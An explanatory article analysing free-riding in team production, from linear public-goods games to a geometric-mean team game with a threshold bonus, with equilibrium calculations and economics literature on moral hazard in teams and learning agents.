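# Free-riding in team production: do learning agents find cooperation when a bonus depends on a contribution threshold?

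## What is the free-rider problem in team production?

Team production is work in which several people make one output together and share what it earns. The free-rider problem arises because each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what that effort adds, so they can gain by leaving the work to others. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied the problem in human groups, and computer scientists now study it in groups of programs that learn by trial and error.

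Suppose four people run a repair shop and split the takings equally. An extra hour of work brings in $20, but whoever works it gives up an hour of free time that they value at $10. The group as a whole comes out $10 ahead. The person who did the work receives only $5 of the $20 and so ends up $5 worse off, while the other three get $5 each without working. Each person would gain $10 if all four worked an extra hour, but nobody will work it if each considers only their own gain or loss.

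Free-riding means contributing less than the group would want because others bear the burden of producing the shared output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the temptation tends to appear: a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back, and one member's choice has little effect on the others' choices. The third condition is less likely to hold in a shop of four, where people notice who went home early and may do the same. David Hume made a similar point about group size in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people can hardly manage it because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

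### The linear public-goods game

Economists study the problem in the laboratory with a game that reproduces its incentives without the workplace. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of such experiments, opens with a simple version. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each student puts between $0 and $5 in an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed therefore costs the giver $1 and returns $0.50 to every student, including the giver.

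Write $a_i$ for what student $i$ puts in and $S$ for what the other three put in between them. Student $i$ goes home with

$$5 - a_i + 0.5\,(a_i + S) = 5 + 0.5\,S - 0.5\,a_i.$$

The amount the others give, $S$, raises this sum but doesn't affect the last term. Each dollar given leaves the giver 50 cents poorer no matter how much the others give, so giving nothing is always the best choice. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy.

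If all four students give $5, each goes home with $10, but if nobody gives anything, each keeps only the original $5. A student who gives nothing while the other three give everything does best, with $12.50 to their $7.50 each. A student who gives $5 while the others give nothing does worst, with $2.50.

A public-goods dilemma is a game of this kind, in which a contribution benefits the group by more than it costs but returns less than its cost to the contributor. In the linear game, the experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$, and each dollar contributed returns $r/n$ to its giver, where $n$ is the number of players. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) gives the range in which a dilemma exists as $1 < r < n$. Below 1, the group gains nothing from contributions, and above $n$, self-interest is enough to make players contribute because they get back more than they give. Ledyard's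 students have $r = 2$ and $n = 4$. With the same doubling and ten players, a dollar would return only 20 cents to its giver. With two players, it would return the full dollar, so a player would gain nothing by holding it back.

Real students usually contribute more than the dominant strategy predicts. According to Ledyard, groups in such experiments usually contribute between $8 and $12 of the possible $20, with some people giving everything and some giving nothing. He also counts at least twelve choices in even this simple design, such as whether the players may talk and when they learn the result, and for each choice at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions. So the prediction of zero is better read as a description of the incentives than as a forecast. The game is still a standard test, and it is now used on AI models too. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection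 of behavioural-science tasks for these models, includes a four-player version with $20 each and the same 50% return.

The prediction that self-interested members contribute nothing also depends on each dollar contributed being worth as much as the last. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) models a team whose output grows more and more slowly as total effort rises. A member's own benefit from the first hours of work can then outweigh the effort, and purely self-interested members will do some work, though less than would be best for the team.

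### Hidden contributions

One remedy for free-riding is to pay people for what they do, for example by letting whoever works the extra hour in the repair shop keep the $20. This requires knowing who did what. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that a team often can't know this, because its members produce a joint output. Their example is two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Weighing the day's load shows how much the pair lifted, but not how much each man contributed. If one of them slackens, the load shrinks a little and the loss falls on both. Alchian and Demsetz thought this was a reason for firms to exist. A firm can appoint someone to watch the workers and let that person keep whatever is left after wages, which gives the watcher a reason to watch carefully. Bengt Holmström later proved a theorem about what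 a team can and cannot achieve by changing how it divides its output.

Yu and Pant apply the argument to software teams, where how easily people can hide low effort depends on the task. Records of code changes are public in open-source projects, and Yu and Pant cite a study of the Apache web server in which the top 15 contributors made over 80% of the changes. A careless code review is much harder to spot, because the record shows the same "approved" whether the reviewer glanced at the change or spent an afternoon on it.

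The dilemma does not depend on contributions being hidden. In Ledyard's experiment, much as with the cargo, everybody learns the total but only the experimenter learns who gave what. If the experimenter opened the envelopes in front of everyone, a dollar would still return 50 cents to its giver, and in a game played once, for money alone, giving nothing would still be the best choice. However, the others could then reward or punish particular people, if the rules or later meetings allowed it.

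A threshold bonus is a remedy for free-riding in teams where only the total contribution can be observed. Every member receives an extra payment if the total reaches a set level, and no extra payment otherwise. Whoever pays the bonus does not need to know how much each member contributed. The drawback is that idle members of a successful team receive the same bonus as everyone else.

### Equilibrium and learning

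To predict what such a bonus would do, we need a way to identify the choices a group might settle on. The usual way is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950 as a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers a test: if all the players announced their choices at the same moment and those choices formed an equilibrium, nobody would want to reconsider after hearing the others.

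Giving nothing is an equilibrium for the four students, because each is better off giving nothing even after learning that the other three gave nothing. If all four give $5, any one of them could keep the $5 instead and leave with $12.50 rather than $10, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for anyone, and here all four students would prefer the outcome in which everyone gives. Holt and Roth call this kind of game a "social dilemma", meaning that a socially desirable action is not an equilibrium. They add that people in experiments often cooperate to some extent, but that this cooperation tends to be unstable.

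The linear game has only one equilibrium, but many games have several, and then the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. For example, two friends who have agreed to meet at the cathedral in a city with two cathedrals are in equilibrium if they both go to the same one, whichever it is. Their interests do not conflict, but they can still miss each other because neither knows where the other is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a coordination problem and distinguishes it from the free-rider problem, in which the parties' interests conflict. A team with a threshold bonus may face both problems.

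Holt and Roth describe several ways to interpret an equilibrium. One is as advice that no player has reason to ignore if the others follow it. Another is as a point where players may settle as they keep adjusting to one another in search of better results. The second interpretation doesn't require sophisticated reasoning from the players, and it is the natural one for learning programs.

The programs in question use reinforcement learning. As Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe the loop, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and uses that reward to update its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. After many rounds the policy should favour actions that bring high reward. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several such agents share one environment.)

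An independent learner is an agent that improves its own policy from its own observations and rewards, treating the other agents as part of its environment. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier distinguished learners that ignore or are unaware of other agents from learners that try to work out the other agents' strategies and the value of joint actions. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) are independent in that each has its own neural network and its own stream of experience, and they share no parameters.

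Independence describes the information an agent learns from. An independent learner need not be selfish, because a programmer could reward each agent with the whole group's average payoff. In the simplest case, however, each agent's reward is its own payoff, so the incentive to free-ride directly affects what it learns.

The method has a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to a false assumption. The learning rule treats the environment as stable, even though it contains other agents whose policies are also changing. An agent that gives $2 in Ledyard's game ends the round with $11.50 if the other three give everything, but with $4 if they give nothing. If all four agents raise their contributions over the same rounds, each will receive larger rewards as it gives more, even though every extra dollar still costs its giver 50 cents. This is the cargo problem from inside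 the team, because the agent's reward is a joint result and its own part in that result is hard to identify.

### The game with a threshold bonus

Now let a team of $n$ agents play a game with both a shared output and a bonus. Each agent has an endowment $e$, and agent $i$ contributes some amount $a_i$ between 0 and $e$. Its payoff is

$$\pi_i = k\,(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n)^{1/n} \;-\; c\,a_i \;+\; B,$$

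where $B = b$ if $a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n \ge T$, and $B = 0$ otherwise.

The first term is the agent's share of the output. It is $k$ times the geometric mean of the contributions, which is the $n$-th root of their product. Contributions of 100, 100, 25 and 25 have a geometric mean of 50, the same as four contributions of 50, although their ordinary average is 62.5. If anyone contributes nothing, the product is zero and so is the output. The second term is the private cost, at $c$ for each unit contributed. The third is the threshold bonus, which every agent receives in full once the sum of the contributions reaches $T$.

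This example uses $n = 4$, $e = 100$, $k = 2$, $c = 1$ and $T = 200$, and varies the size of the bonus, $b$. Its outline comes from TeamProduction-v0, a test environment for learning agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes the environment as having four agents, a geometric-mean output, a private cost and a bonus threshold at half the total endowment. When all four agents contribute the same amount, the payoffs are as follows.

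| Each agent contributes | Share of output | Cost | Total contributed | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 + *b* |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 100 + *b* |

These payoffs are the gains and losses from contributing. They exclude the endowment, which would add 100 to every payoff and change no comparison. When all agents contribute the same amount, each gains one unit for every unit it contributes, apart from the bonus. This is the same payoff as in the linear game.

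The team earns most when everyone contributes 100, whatever the size of $b$. The bonus requires only half of that total, so a team can collect it and still earn well below its maximum. A team can also collect the bonus with an unfair split of contributions. If the agents contribute 100, 100, 25 and 25, the total is 250, which is enough for the bonus, and each agent's share of the output is again 100. The two agents who gave 100 are each left with $b$, while the two who gave 25 each have 75 + $b$.

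All four agents would rank the three rows of the table in the same order, but none of them can choose a row. Each picks one number out of four, sees what it earned, and adjusts while the other three do the same. Will agents that learn independently reach the bonus?

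## What does the geometric mean do to the incentive to free-ride?

We first consider the case without a bonus ($b = 0$). In the linear game, an agent earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, but when output follows the geometric mean, the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute.

### How much a self-interested agent gives

An agent's best response is the contribution that earns it the most, given what the others do. Suppose that each of the other $n-1$ agents contributes $A$ and the remaining agent contributes $x$. Its payoff is

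$$\pi(x) = k\,x^{1/n}A^{(n-1)/n} - c\,x.$$

The agent gains by raising $x$ for as long as one more unit returns more than it costs. The return on one more unit is the derivative of the first term, so the best $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{A}{x}\right)^{(n-1)/n} = c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x^* = A\left(\frac{k}{nc}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

An agent can't give more than its endowment, so if the formula yields more than $e$, the best response is $e$. If the others contribute unequal amounts, the same formula holds with $A$ as the geometric mean of their contributions.

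In the running example, $k/(nc)$ is one half and the exponent is $4/3$, so the best response is $0.397A$. If an agent's three teammates each give 100, its best response is to give 39.7. Compared with giving 100, it loses 41.3 in output but saves 60.3 in cost, which raises its payoff from 100 to 119. Each teammate also loses 41.3 in output but saves nothing, so its payoff falls from 100 to 58.7.

The teammates have the same reason to cut back. If all four start at 100 and each then gives its best response to the previous round, their contributions fall to 39.7, 15.7 and 6.25 over the next three rounds and keep shrinking towards zero. Their payoffs fall by the same amounts, because each agent's payoff equals its contribution when everyone gives the same. This calculation assumes that agents know the payoff formula and respond to it exactly. A learning agent learns only from its rewards and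 may behave differently.

The game is a public-goods dilemma for the same range of values as the linear game. When all agents contribute equal amounts, one more unit from any of them returns $k/n$ to its giver. The other agents receive $k/n$ each as well, so the group as a whole receives $k$. The unit is worth its cost to the group if $k > c$, and not worth its cost to the giver if $k/n < c$. Both hold when

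$$1 < \frac{k}{c} < n.$$

In the example, $k/c = 2$ and $n = 4$, so an agent who matches its teammates gets back half of what the next unit costs, as Ledyard's students did. The two games differ when an agent gives much less than the rest. If the others each give 100, the next unit returns 0.5 times its cost to an agent giving 100, 2.8 times to an agent giving 10, and 15.8 times to an agent giving 1.

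### Why zero is always an equilibrium

If the other three agents give nothing, the fourth agent's contribution multiplies zero. It costs $c$ per unit and returns nothing, so the fourth agent should give nothing too, however large $k$ is.

When $k < nc$, there is no other equilibrium. If one agent contributes zero, the best response for all the others is also zero, so an equilibrium can't mix zeros with positive contributions. Suppose instead that everyone contributes something, and write $g$ for the geometric mean of all $n$ contributions. The last unit from agent $i$ returns $kg/(na_i)$, which must be at least $c$, or the agent would contribute less. So $a_i$ can be at most $kg/(nc)$. Since $k < nc$, every agent would have to contribute less than the geometric mean, which is impossible.

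When $k$ exceeds $nc$, full contribution becomes a second equilibrium. The multiplier in the best response is above 1, so each agent does best by giving more than its teammates, up to its full endowment. With $k = 5$ in the example, the multiplier is about 1.35, and a team that starts at 10 each would reach 100 in eight rounds of best responses. The game is no longer a dilemma, but zero contribution is still an equilibrium, whereas in the linear game it stops being one as soon as a unit returns more to the giver than it costs. If one of the four agents gives nothing in the first round and the others give 10, best responses take the whole team to zero in two rounds, even though nobody has a reason to free-ride.

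*Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (Ray, Baland and Dagnelie, 2007) finds a similar zero equilibrium in a model where members of a joint project choose how much effort to make and divide the output by fixed shares. Efforts are complementary when one member's effort is worth more if the others work too. The all-zero equilibrium appears once this complementarity is at least as strong as in the geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form. The paper sets this equilibrium aside and studies another in which everybody works. The model always has such an equilibrium because doubling everyone's effort less than doubles the output, so the first units of effort are the most productive. In the team game here, doubling every contribution doubles the output, and there is no equilibrium with positive contributions while the dilemma lasts.

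### Four ways of combining effort

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, proposed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount of the good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when one person's success secures a prize for all. He concluded that the shortfall in public goods is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and worse under the best-shot rule.

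The economist Richard Cornes extended the analysis in 1993 to rules that lie between these cases. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, treat them all as members of one family. With equal weights, scaled so that a team whose members all give $x$ always gets $x$, the family is

$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{a_1^{\,\rho} + a_2^{\,\rho} + \cdots + a_n^{\,\rho}}{n}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

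Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the ordinary average, which is the linear game. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. It approaches the minimum as $\rho \to -\infty$ and the maximum as $\rho \to \infty$. Lower values of $\rho$ mean stronger complementarity.

The table shows the fourth agent's payoff under each rule in the running example, with $k = 2$, $c = 1$ and three teammates who each give 100.

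| Fourth agent gives | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 130 | 119 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 | 145 | 102 | 10 | 190 |
| 1 | 149.5 | 62 | 1 | 199 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Only the geometric mean makes partial free-riding the agent's best choice. Under the average and the maximum, the agent does best by giving nothing. Under the minimum, it does best by matching its teammates. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives the same result for weakest-link games in general, where a player's best response is to match the lowest investment among the others.

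The equilibria also differ. With the average, the only equilibrium is for every agent to give nothing. With the minimum, it is an equilibrium for all four agents to give the same amount, whatever that amount is from 0 to 100. Cornes and Hartley prove a similar result for a much wider class of preferences. With the maximum, one agent gives 100 and the other three give nothing. A lone giver still profits from giving everything, so the team's difficulty is settling which agent gives.

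*Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) connects the economists' rules to psychologist Ivan Steiner's theory of group productivity, which sorts tasks by how individual efforts combine. For example, the pulls add up in a tug-of-war, while the slowest soldier can set the pace of a marching column. In the paper's simulations, teams whose members had similar levels of expertise did better at tasks that depend heavily on the weakest members, and mixed teams did better at tasks where the strongest members matter most.

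Stronger complementarity does not by itself turn free-riders into contributors. *Complementarity in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy, 2015) analyses a very similar four-player game, in which a full-contribution equilibrium appears once $\rho$ falls below 0.602. But its formula doesn't divide by $n$ inside the brackets, so a lower $\rho$ also makes the team more productive. If all four players give one token, each gets back 1.6 tokens at $\rho = 1$ and about 5.2 at $\rho = 0.54$, the strongest complementarity in the design. This extra productivity creates the second equilibrium. If equal contributions produce the same output whatever the value of $\rho$, one more unit returns $k/n$ to its giver at every finite $\rho$, and full contribution is an equilibrium only if that return covers the cost.

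### A weakest link only at zero

Pant and Yu specify the geometric mean for TeamProduction-v0, though they also give a sum-based formula for the group of environments it belongs to. They say the geometric mean has a "weakest-link" property because a single agent who contributes nothing reduces the joint output to zero. That description is misleading when every agent contributes something, since output can then be far higher than the smallest contribution. If three agents give 100 and the fourth gives 1, the minimum is 1 but the geometric mean is 31.6. In a team of ten, with nine agents at 100 and one at 1, it is 63. Pant and Yu's graph of output against one agent's contribution is a smooth curve that reaches zero only when the contribution does.

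A better name is "weaker-link", which Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, credit to Cornes and use for goods where the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the next smallest has the next largest, and so on. In pest control, one of their examples, a farmer who does more than the least careful neighbour still helps, but by less and less. The geometric mean fits this description as long as everyone contributes something. If only one member of the team contributes, the geometric mean is zero, whereas Arce and Sandler allow a lone contributor to a weaker-link good to achieve something.

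The name matters because the two rules lead to opposite predictions about a team that is already cooperating. Suppose all four agents give 100 and one considers giving 99. Under the minimum, it would lose 2 in output to save 1 in cost, so it stays at 100 and cooperation holds without a bonus. Under the geometric mean, it would lose only 0.5 in output to save 1 in cost, so it cuts back.

A rule that is close to the minimum doesn't solve this. In the running example, the best response is $0.61A$ at $\rho = -1$, $0.91A$ at $\rho = -10$ and $0.99A$ at $\rho = -100$, so contributions decline more slowly but still end at zero. Cornes and Hartley find a related gap in a model where people value their private money more as it runs short. In one of their examples, four people have 100 each and care equally about private spending and the public good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, everyone gives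 50. But as $\rho$ falls towards the weakest-link rule, equilibrium contributions approach only 20 each, and people in larger groups give even less.

Cooperation depends on the loss from a small cut in contribution, and very little on the loss from contributing nothing. Arce and Sandler give two examples in which two countries can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both supply 2, each receives a benefit of 8 and nets 4. In the first example, a country that cuts its supply to 1 unit still receives 6, so it also nets 4. It gains nothing by cutting, so both countries supplying 2 is an equilibrium. In the second example, the same country would receive 6.5 and net 4.5. It gains 0.5 by cutting, so both countries supplying 2 is not an equilibrium.

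The root in the geometric mean also reduces how much a weak member lowers the team's output. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game for AI language models that omits the root. Each of five workers on a team chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and the team's output depends on the product of the five efforts, each taken as a fraction of 10. The instructions compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because of one faulty O-ring. If one worker drops from full to half effort, the product falls by 50%, while the geometric mean would fall by 13%. If all five do, the product falls by 97% and the geometric mean by 50%. A result from one game therefore doesn't carry over directly to the other, though in both a single effort of zero reduces the output to zero.

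### Costly to quit, costly to start

With complementarity, an agent that free-rides heavily lowers its own payoff. In the linear version of the example, an agent whose teammates give 100 can raise its payoff from 100 to 150 by giving nothing. With the geometric mean, giving nothing reduces its payoff from 100 to 0, and the most it can gain by giving less is 19.

For the same reason, an agent that tries to start cooperation loses more with the geometric mean. Suppose one agent gives 100 and the other three give 1 each. In the linear game, its payoff is -48.5. With the geometric mean, its payoff is -93.7, because one large contribution produces very little when the others are small. If the others give nothing, the geometric mean is zero and the agent loses the full 100.

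Both effects arise because each agent's best response rises and falls with the others' contributions. Cornes and Hartley describe two opposing forces. When contributions simply add up, a person who receives more of the public good from others is inclined to give less. Strong complementarity adds a force in the other direction, because the others' efforts make the person's own effort more productive. Only the second force operates in the team game, because payoffs are linear in cost and output. If its teammates double or halve their contributions, an agent's best response doubles or halves too.

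Fenig and colleagues point out that, for a given average, an agent's best contribution falls as its teammates' contributions become more unequal. In the running example, an agent should give 19.8 if its teammates give 50 each, but 14.1 if they give 90, 50 and 10, because the teammate giving 90 doesn't make up for the one giving 10.

This affects how a team should divide what it makes. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that joint projects often work best when one member has most of the stake, since that member will do the work even if nobody else does. That reason is weaker under complementarity, because one member's work is of little use alone. Ray and colleagues measure how easily one person's effort can replace another's with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for a sum, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. In their model, when the elasticity is 2 or below,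 equal shares give the highest total payoff and every step towards equality raises it. So equal shares are probably not what makes the team game hard.

An agent's best response rises with its teammates' contributions but is always smaller than what they give. If all agents start at full contribution, one round of best responses cuts the team's total from 400 to 159, below the 200 that the bonus requires. A bonus can stop that fall only if an agent would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by cutting back.

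## When does a threshold bonus make cooperation an equilibrium?

A team could try to stop that fall without outside money by dividing its output differently, but Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium if the members always receive the whole output between them. This includes rules that cut some members' pay when output is low and give the difference to the others.

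### Why a different division fails

The theorem is about a team whose members can see their total output but not one another's effort. A sharing rule sets each member's payment for every level of output, and the payments always add up to that output. Effort is efficient when it maximizes output minus the total cost of effort. If output and costs change smoothly with effort, and efficiency requires some work from everyone, no sharing rule makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium.

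*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives the idea behind the proof. To apply it to the repair shop, suppose the four workers keep adding hours until each worker's last hour brings in $10, which is what an hour of free time is worth to them. If one worker skips that hour, takings fall by $10. Nobody knows who skipped it, so a rule that deters all four must cut each worker's pay by at least $10, or $40 in total. But the workers divide all the takings, so their total pay falls by only $10. At least one of them therefore loses $2.50 or less by skipping an hour and gains $10 worth of free time. Sudden jumps in the sharing rule don't help, because the pay cuts still add up to only $10.

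Holmström's remedy was to let the missing $30 leave the team. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed payment, larger than the cost of their efficient effort, if output reaches the efficient level. If output falls short by any amount, nobody receives anything. A member who works less loses the whole payment, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. The same kind of contract works for a single worker when there is no uncertainty, without conflict over shares. The employer pays a fixed wage if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, as Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

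Threshold bonuses also appear where contracts are unenforceable. Kvaløy and Olsen (2013), in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, studied a firm that keeps its promises only because it wants the working relationship to continue. When the firm can observe only total output, its best scheme pays every worker the largest possible bonus if output is above a threshold and the smallest, or none, if it is below.

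Holmström's theorem also assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that a team whose members dislike risk enough can keep all its output and still sustain efficient effort. After a shortfall, the team either fines one member chosen at random and divides the proceeds among the others, or fines everyone except one random member, who receives the proceeds. The fines and proceeds cancel out across the team, but the risk deters members who dislike it from shirking. It wouldn't deter an agent that maximises its average payoff, as the agents in the team game do.

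### Teams that escape the theorem

Legros and Matthews (1993) found a condition that separates the teams that can sustain efficient effort from those that can't. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, sets it out as follows. Let $W$ be the team's efficient surplus, which is output minus effort costs, and suppose that output comes out at some other level $y$. Any member $i$ could have caused this by changing their own effort to some level $a_i(y)$, at a cost of $v_i(a_i(y))$. To deter that change, the sharing rule must leave the member no better off than in the efficient outcome. Adding up this requirement for all the members gives

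$$y - \sum_i v_i(a_i(y)) \le W \quad \text{for every } y.$$

In the running example, the efficient outcome is for everyone to give 100. The four shares of output total 800 and the costs total 400, so $W = 400$. If one agent cuts its contribution to 39.7, the four shares total 635. A rule that deters all four agents from making this cut can pay out at most 400 plus four times 39.7, or about 559. The remaining 76, about 19 per agent, has to leave the team. The condition fails in this way for every $k/c$ between 1 and $n$, the range where the dilemma exists, so a team that keeps all its output can't sustain full contribution in that range.

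Strong complementarity between contributions prevents free-riding only in the extreme case. Legros and Matthews showed that efficiency is possible when output depends only on the smallest contribution, as under the minimum rule. Under that rule, an agent that cuts its contribution to 39.7 reduces total output to 317, and equal shares are enough to deter the cut. Under the geometric mean, the agent loses too little from a small cut to be deterred.

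They also showed that most teams whose members choose from a finite list of actions can sustain efficiency. Deviations by different members will usually lead to different outputs, so the team can tell from the output who deviated. Four identical agents can't do this, but full contribution can still be an equilibrium if their list of actions is short enough. If each agent can give only 0 or 100, full contribution is an equilibrium without a bonus, because giving 0 lowers an agent's payoff from 100 to 0. If they can also give 50, an agent that does so while the others give 100 earns 118, so full contribution is no longer an equilibrium.

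Teams with smooth production can come close to efficiency if one member occasionally chooses an inefficient action at random. How close they come depends on how large a penalty the members can bear. Miller proved that a team of three or more can reach full efficiency without unlimited fines if one member observes what at least one other does and reports on it. The agents in the team game make no such reports, so this result does not apply to them.

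### The smallest bonus that works

A threshold bonus resembles a kind of public good that economists have studied separately, one that exists only if contributions cover its cost. In *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989), the good is a streetlight. Suppose it costs $1 and two neighbours value it at 60 cents each. Each contributes as much as they like, and a collector buys the light if the total is at least $1 and otherwise returns the money. Every division that adds up to exactly $1, with neither neighbour paying more than 60 cents, is an equilibrium, because paying less would lose them the light and paying more would gain them nothing.

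The team bonus works in the same way when contributions add up exactly to the threshold. Suppose all four agents give 50, so that the total is 200 and each earns $50 + b$. An agent that gives any less forfeits the bonus for everyone, so its most profitable cut is to its best response without a bonus, which is 0.397 times what each of the others gives, or 19.8. Its share of the output then falls from 100 to 79.4, and subtracting its contribution leaves a payoff of 59.5 (calculated from unrounded figures). Cutting gains it 9.5 before counting the lost bonus.

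If $b$ is above 9.53, the agent does better by staying at 50. It has no reason to give more than 50 either, since another unit takes 1 from its payoff, returns only half a unit of output and adds nothing to the bonus. So it is an equilibrium for all four agents to give 50.

For other values of the parameters within the dilemma range, the smallest bonus that supports equal contributions at the threshold is

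$$b_{\min} = \frac{T}{n}\left[(n-1)\,c\left(\frac{k}{nc}\right)^{n/(n-1)} - (k-c)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is what a defecting agent earns per unit its teammates contribute, and the second is what it would have earned by matching them. In the example, the terms are 1.19 and 1, and their difference times 50 is 9.53. The required bonus rises in proportion to the threshold and falls as the team becomes more productive. With the other values unchanged, the bonus is about 23.6 when $k$ is barely above 1 and approaches zero as $k$ approaches 4.

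Under linear production with the same returns, the smallest bonus that sustains cooperation is 25. An agent whose three teammates each give 50 would give nothing, receive half of their 150 and earn 75, which is 25 more than it earns by giving 50. The geometric mean cuts the required bonus by more than half because the defector reduces its own share of the output.

### Why full contribution is still out of reach

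The best outcome for the team is for every agent to contribute 100, but this is not an equilibrium, however large the bonus is. If one agent cuts its contribution from 100 to 39.7, the total is 339.7, well above the threshold, so the agent keeps the bonus and earns $119 + b$ instead of $100 + b$.

The same problem arises at every total above 200. A contributor can give slightly less without losing the bonus, so the argument that ruled out positive contributions in the game without a bonus applies again. It also applies to totals between 0 and 200, where there is no bonus to lose. The only equilibria are therefore the zero equilibrium and the threshold equilibria, in which contributions add up to exactly 200.

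Bagnoli and Lipman met a similar problem when they allowed the neighbours to buy more than one streetlight in a single round of giving. Suppose two people each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are best for the pair, but buying both requires at least one person to pay 1 or more. By paying 1 less, that person loses only the second light, worth 0.7, and so gains 0.3. The efficient number of lights is an equilibrium only if a small cut in giving causes a large loss. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore proposed collecting for one light at a time, so that each light has its own all-or-nothing target.

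A threshold bonus creates such a loss only at the threshold, which here is a total contribution of 200. If the threshold were 400, any cut from full contribution would forfeit the bonus, and a bonus above 19.1 would make full contribution an equilibrium. That minimum is the same 19 per agent that had to leave the team under Legros and Matthews's condition. Holmström's scheme sets the target at the efficient output so that any shortfall forfeits the bonus. With the threshold at 200, a larger bonus makes agents more reluctant to fall below 200 but gives them no reason to go above it.

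### Unequal splits

Many unequal divisions of the 200 are also equilibria if the bonus is large enough. No agent can be contributing so little that it would gain by contributing more, and the bonus must outweigh the most that any agent could gain by contributing less. The required bonus usually depends on the agents that contribute most, because they have the most to save.

| Contributions | Each agent's share of output | Smallest bonus |
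|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 60, 60, 40, 40 | 98 | 16.5 |
| 80, 40, 40, 40 | 95 | 32.5 |
| 80, 80, 20, 20 | 80 | 37.8 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the fourth row, the agents giving 80 receive the same amount back in output, so they are left with only the bonus. The two agents giving 20 earn the bonus plus 60. If these two gave less and the others made up the difference, the two would earn more by raising their contributions again. A split of 85, 85, 15 and 15 is therefore not an equilibrium at any bonus.

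The last row passes both tests, even though the team produces nothing. Neither of the two agents who give nothing can restore output alone, because the other's zero contribution keeps the product at zero. With a bonus above 100, the two givers are better off covering the whole target than losing the bonus. The team still collects the bonus because it depends on the sum of contributions, while output depends on their product. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the American bank Wells Fargo as a real case of powerful but misaligned incentives, because some managers there sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

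A larger bonus has the drawback of making more unequal divisions stable: with $b = 10$, only nearly equal divisions are equilibria, but with $b = 40$, much more unequal ones are too. An agent giving 80 would prefer an equal split, but it can't get one by cutting its contribution to 50, because the team would then miss the target.

All of these equilibria rely on a sharp threshold that the agents can hit exactly. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that uncertainty about the amount required often leads to too little provision in every Nash equilibrium. The same happens in the team game if $b = 20$, twice what a known threshold of 200 requires, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 170 and 230. One more unit then raises the chance of a bonus by one in sixty, which is worth a third of a unit. The agent also gets back half a unit of output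 when all contribute equally, so the total return is 0.83 for a cost of 1. Every agent would therefore contribute less, and only the zero equilibrium remains.

### Why the zero equilibrium survives

If nobody else contributes, an agent would have to give 200 to earn the bonus, but it has only 100, so anything it gives is lost. Even an agent with 200 would contribute alone only if the bonus were more than 200, because its contribution would produce no output.

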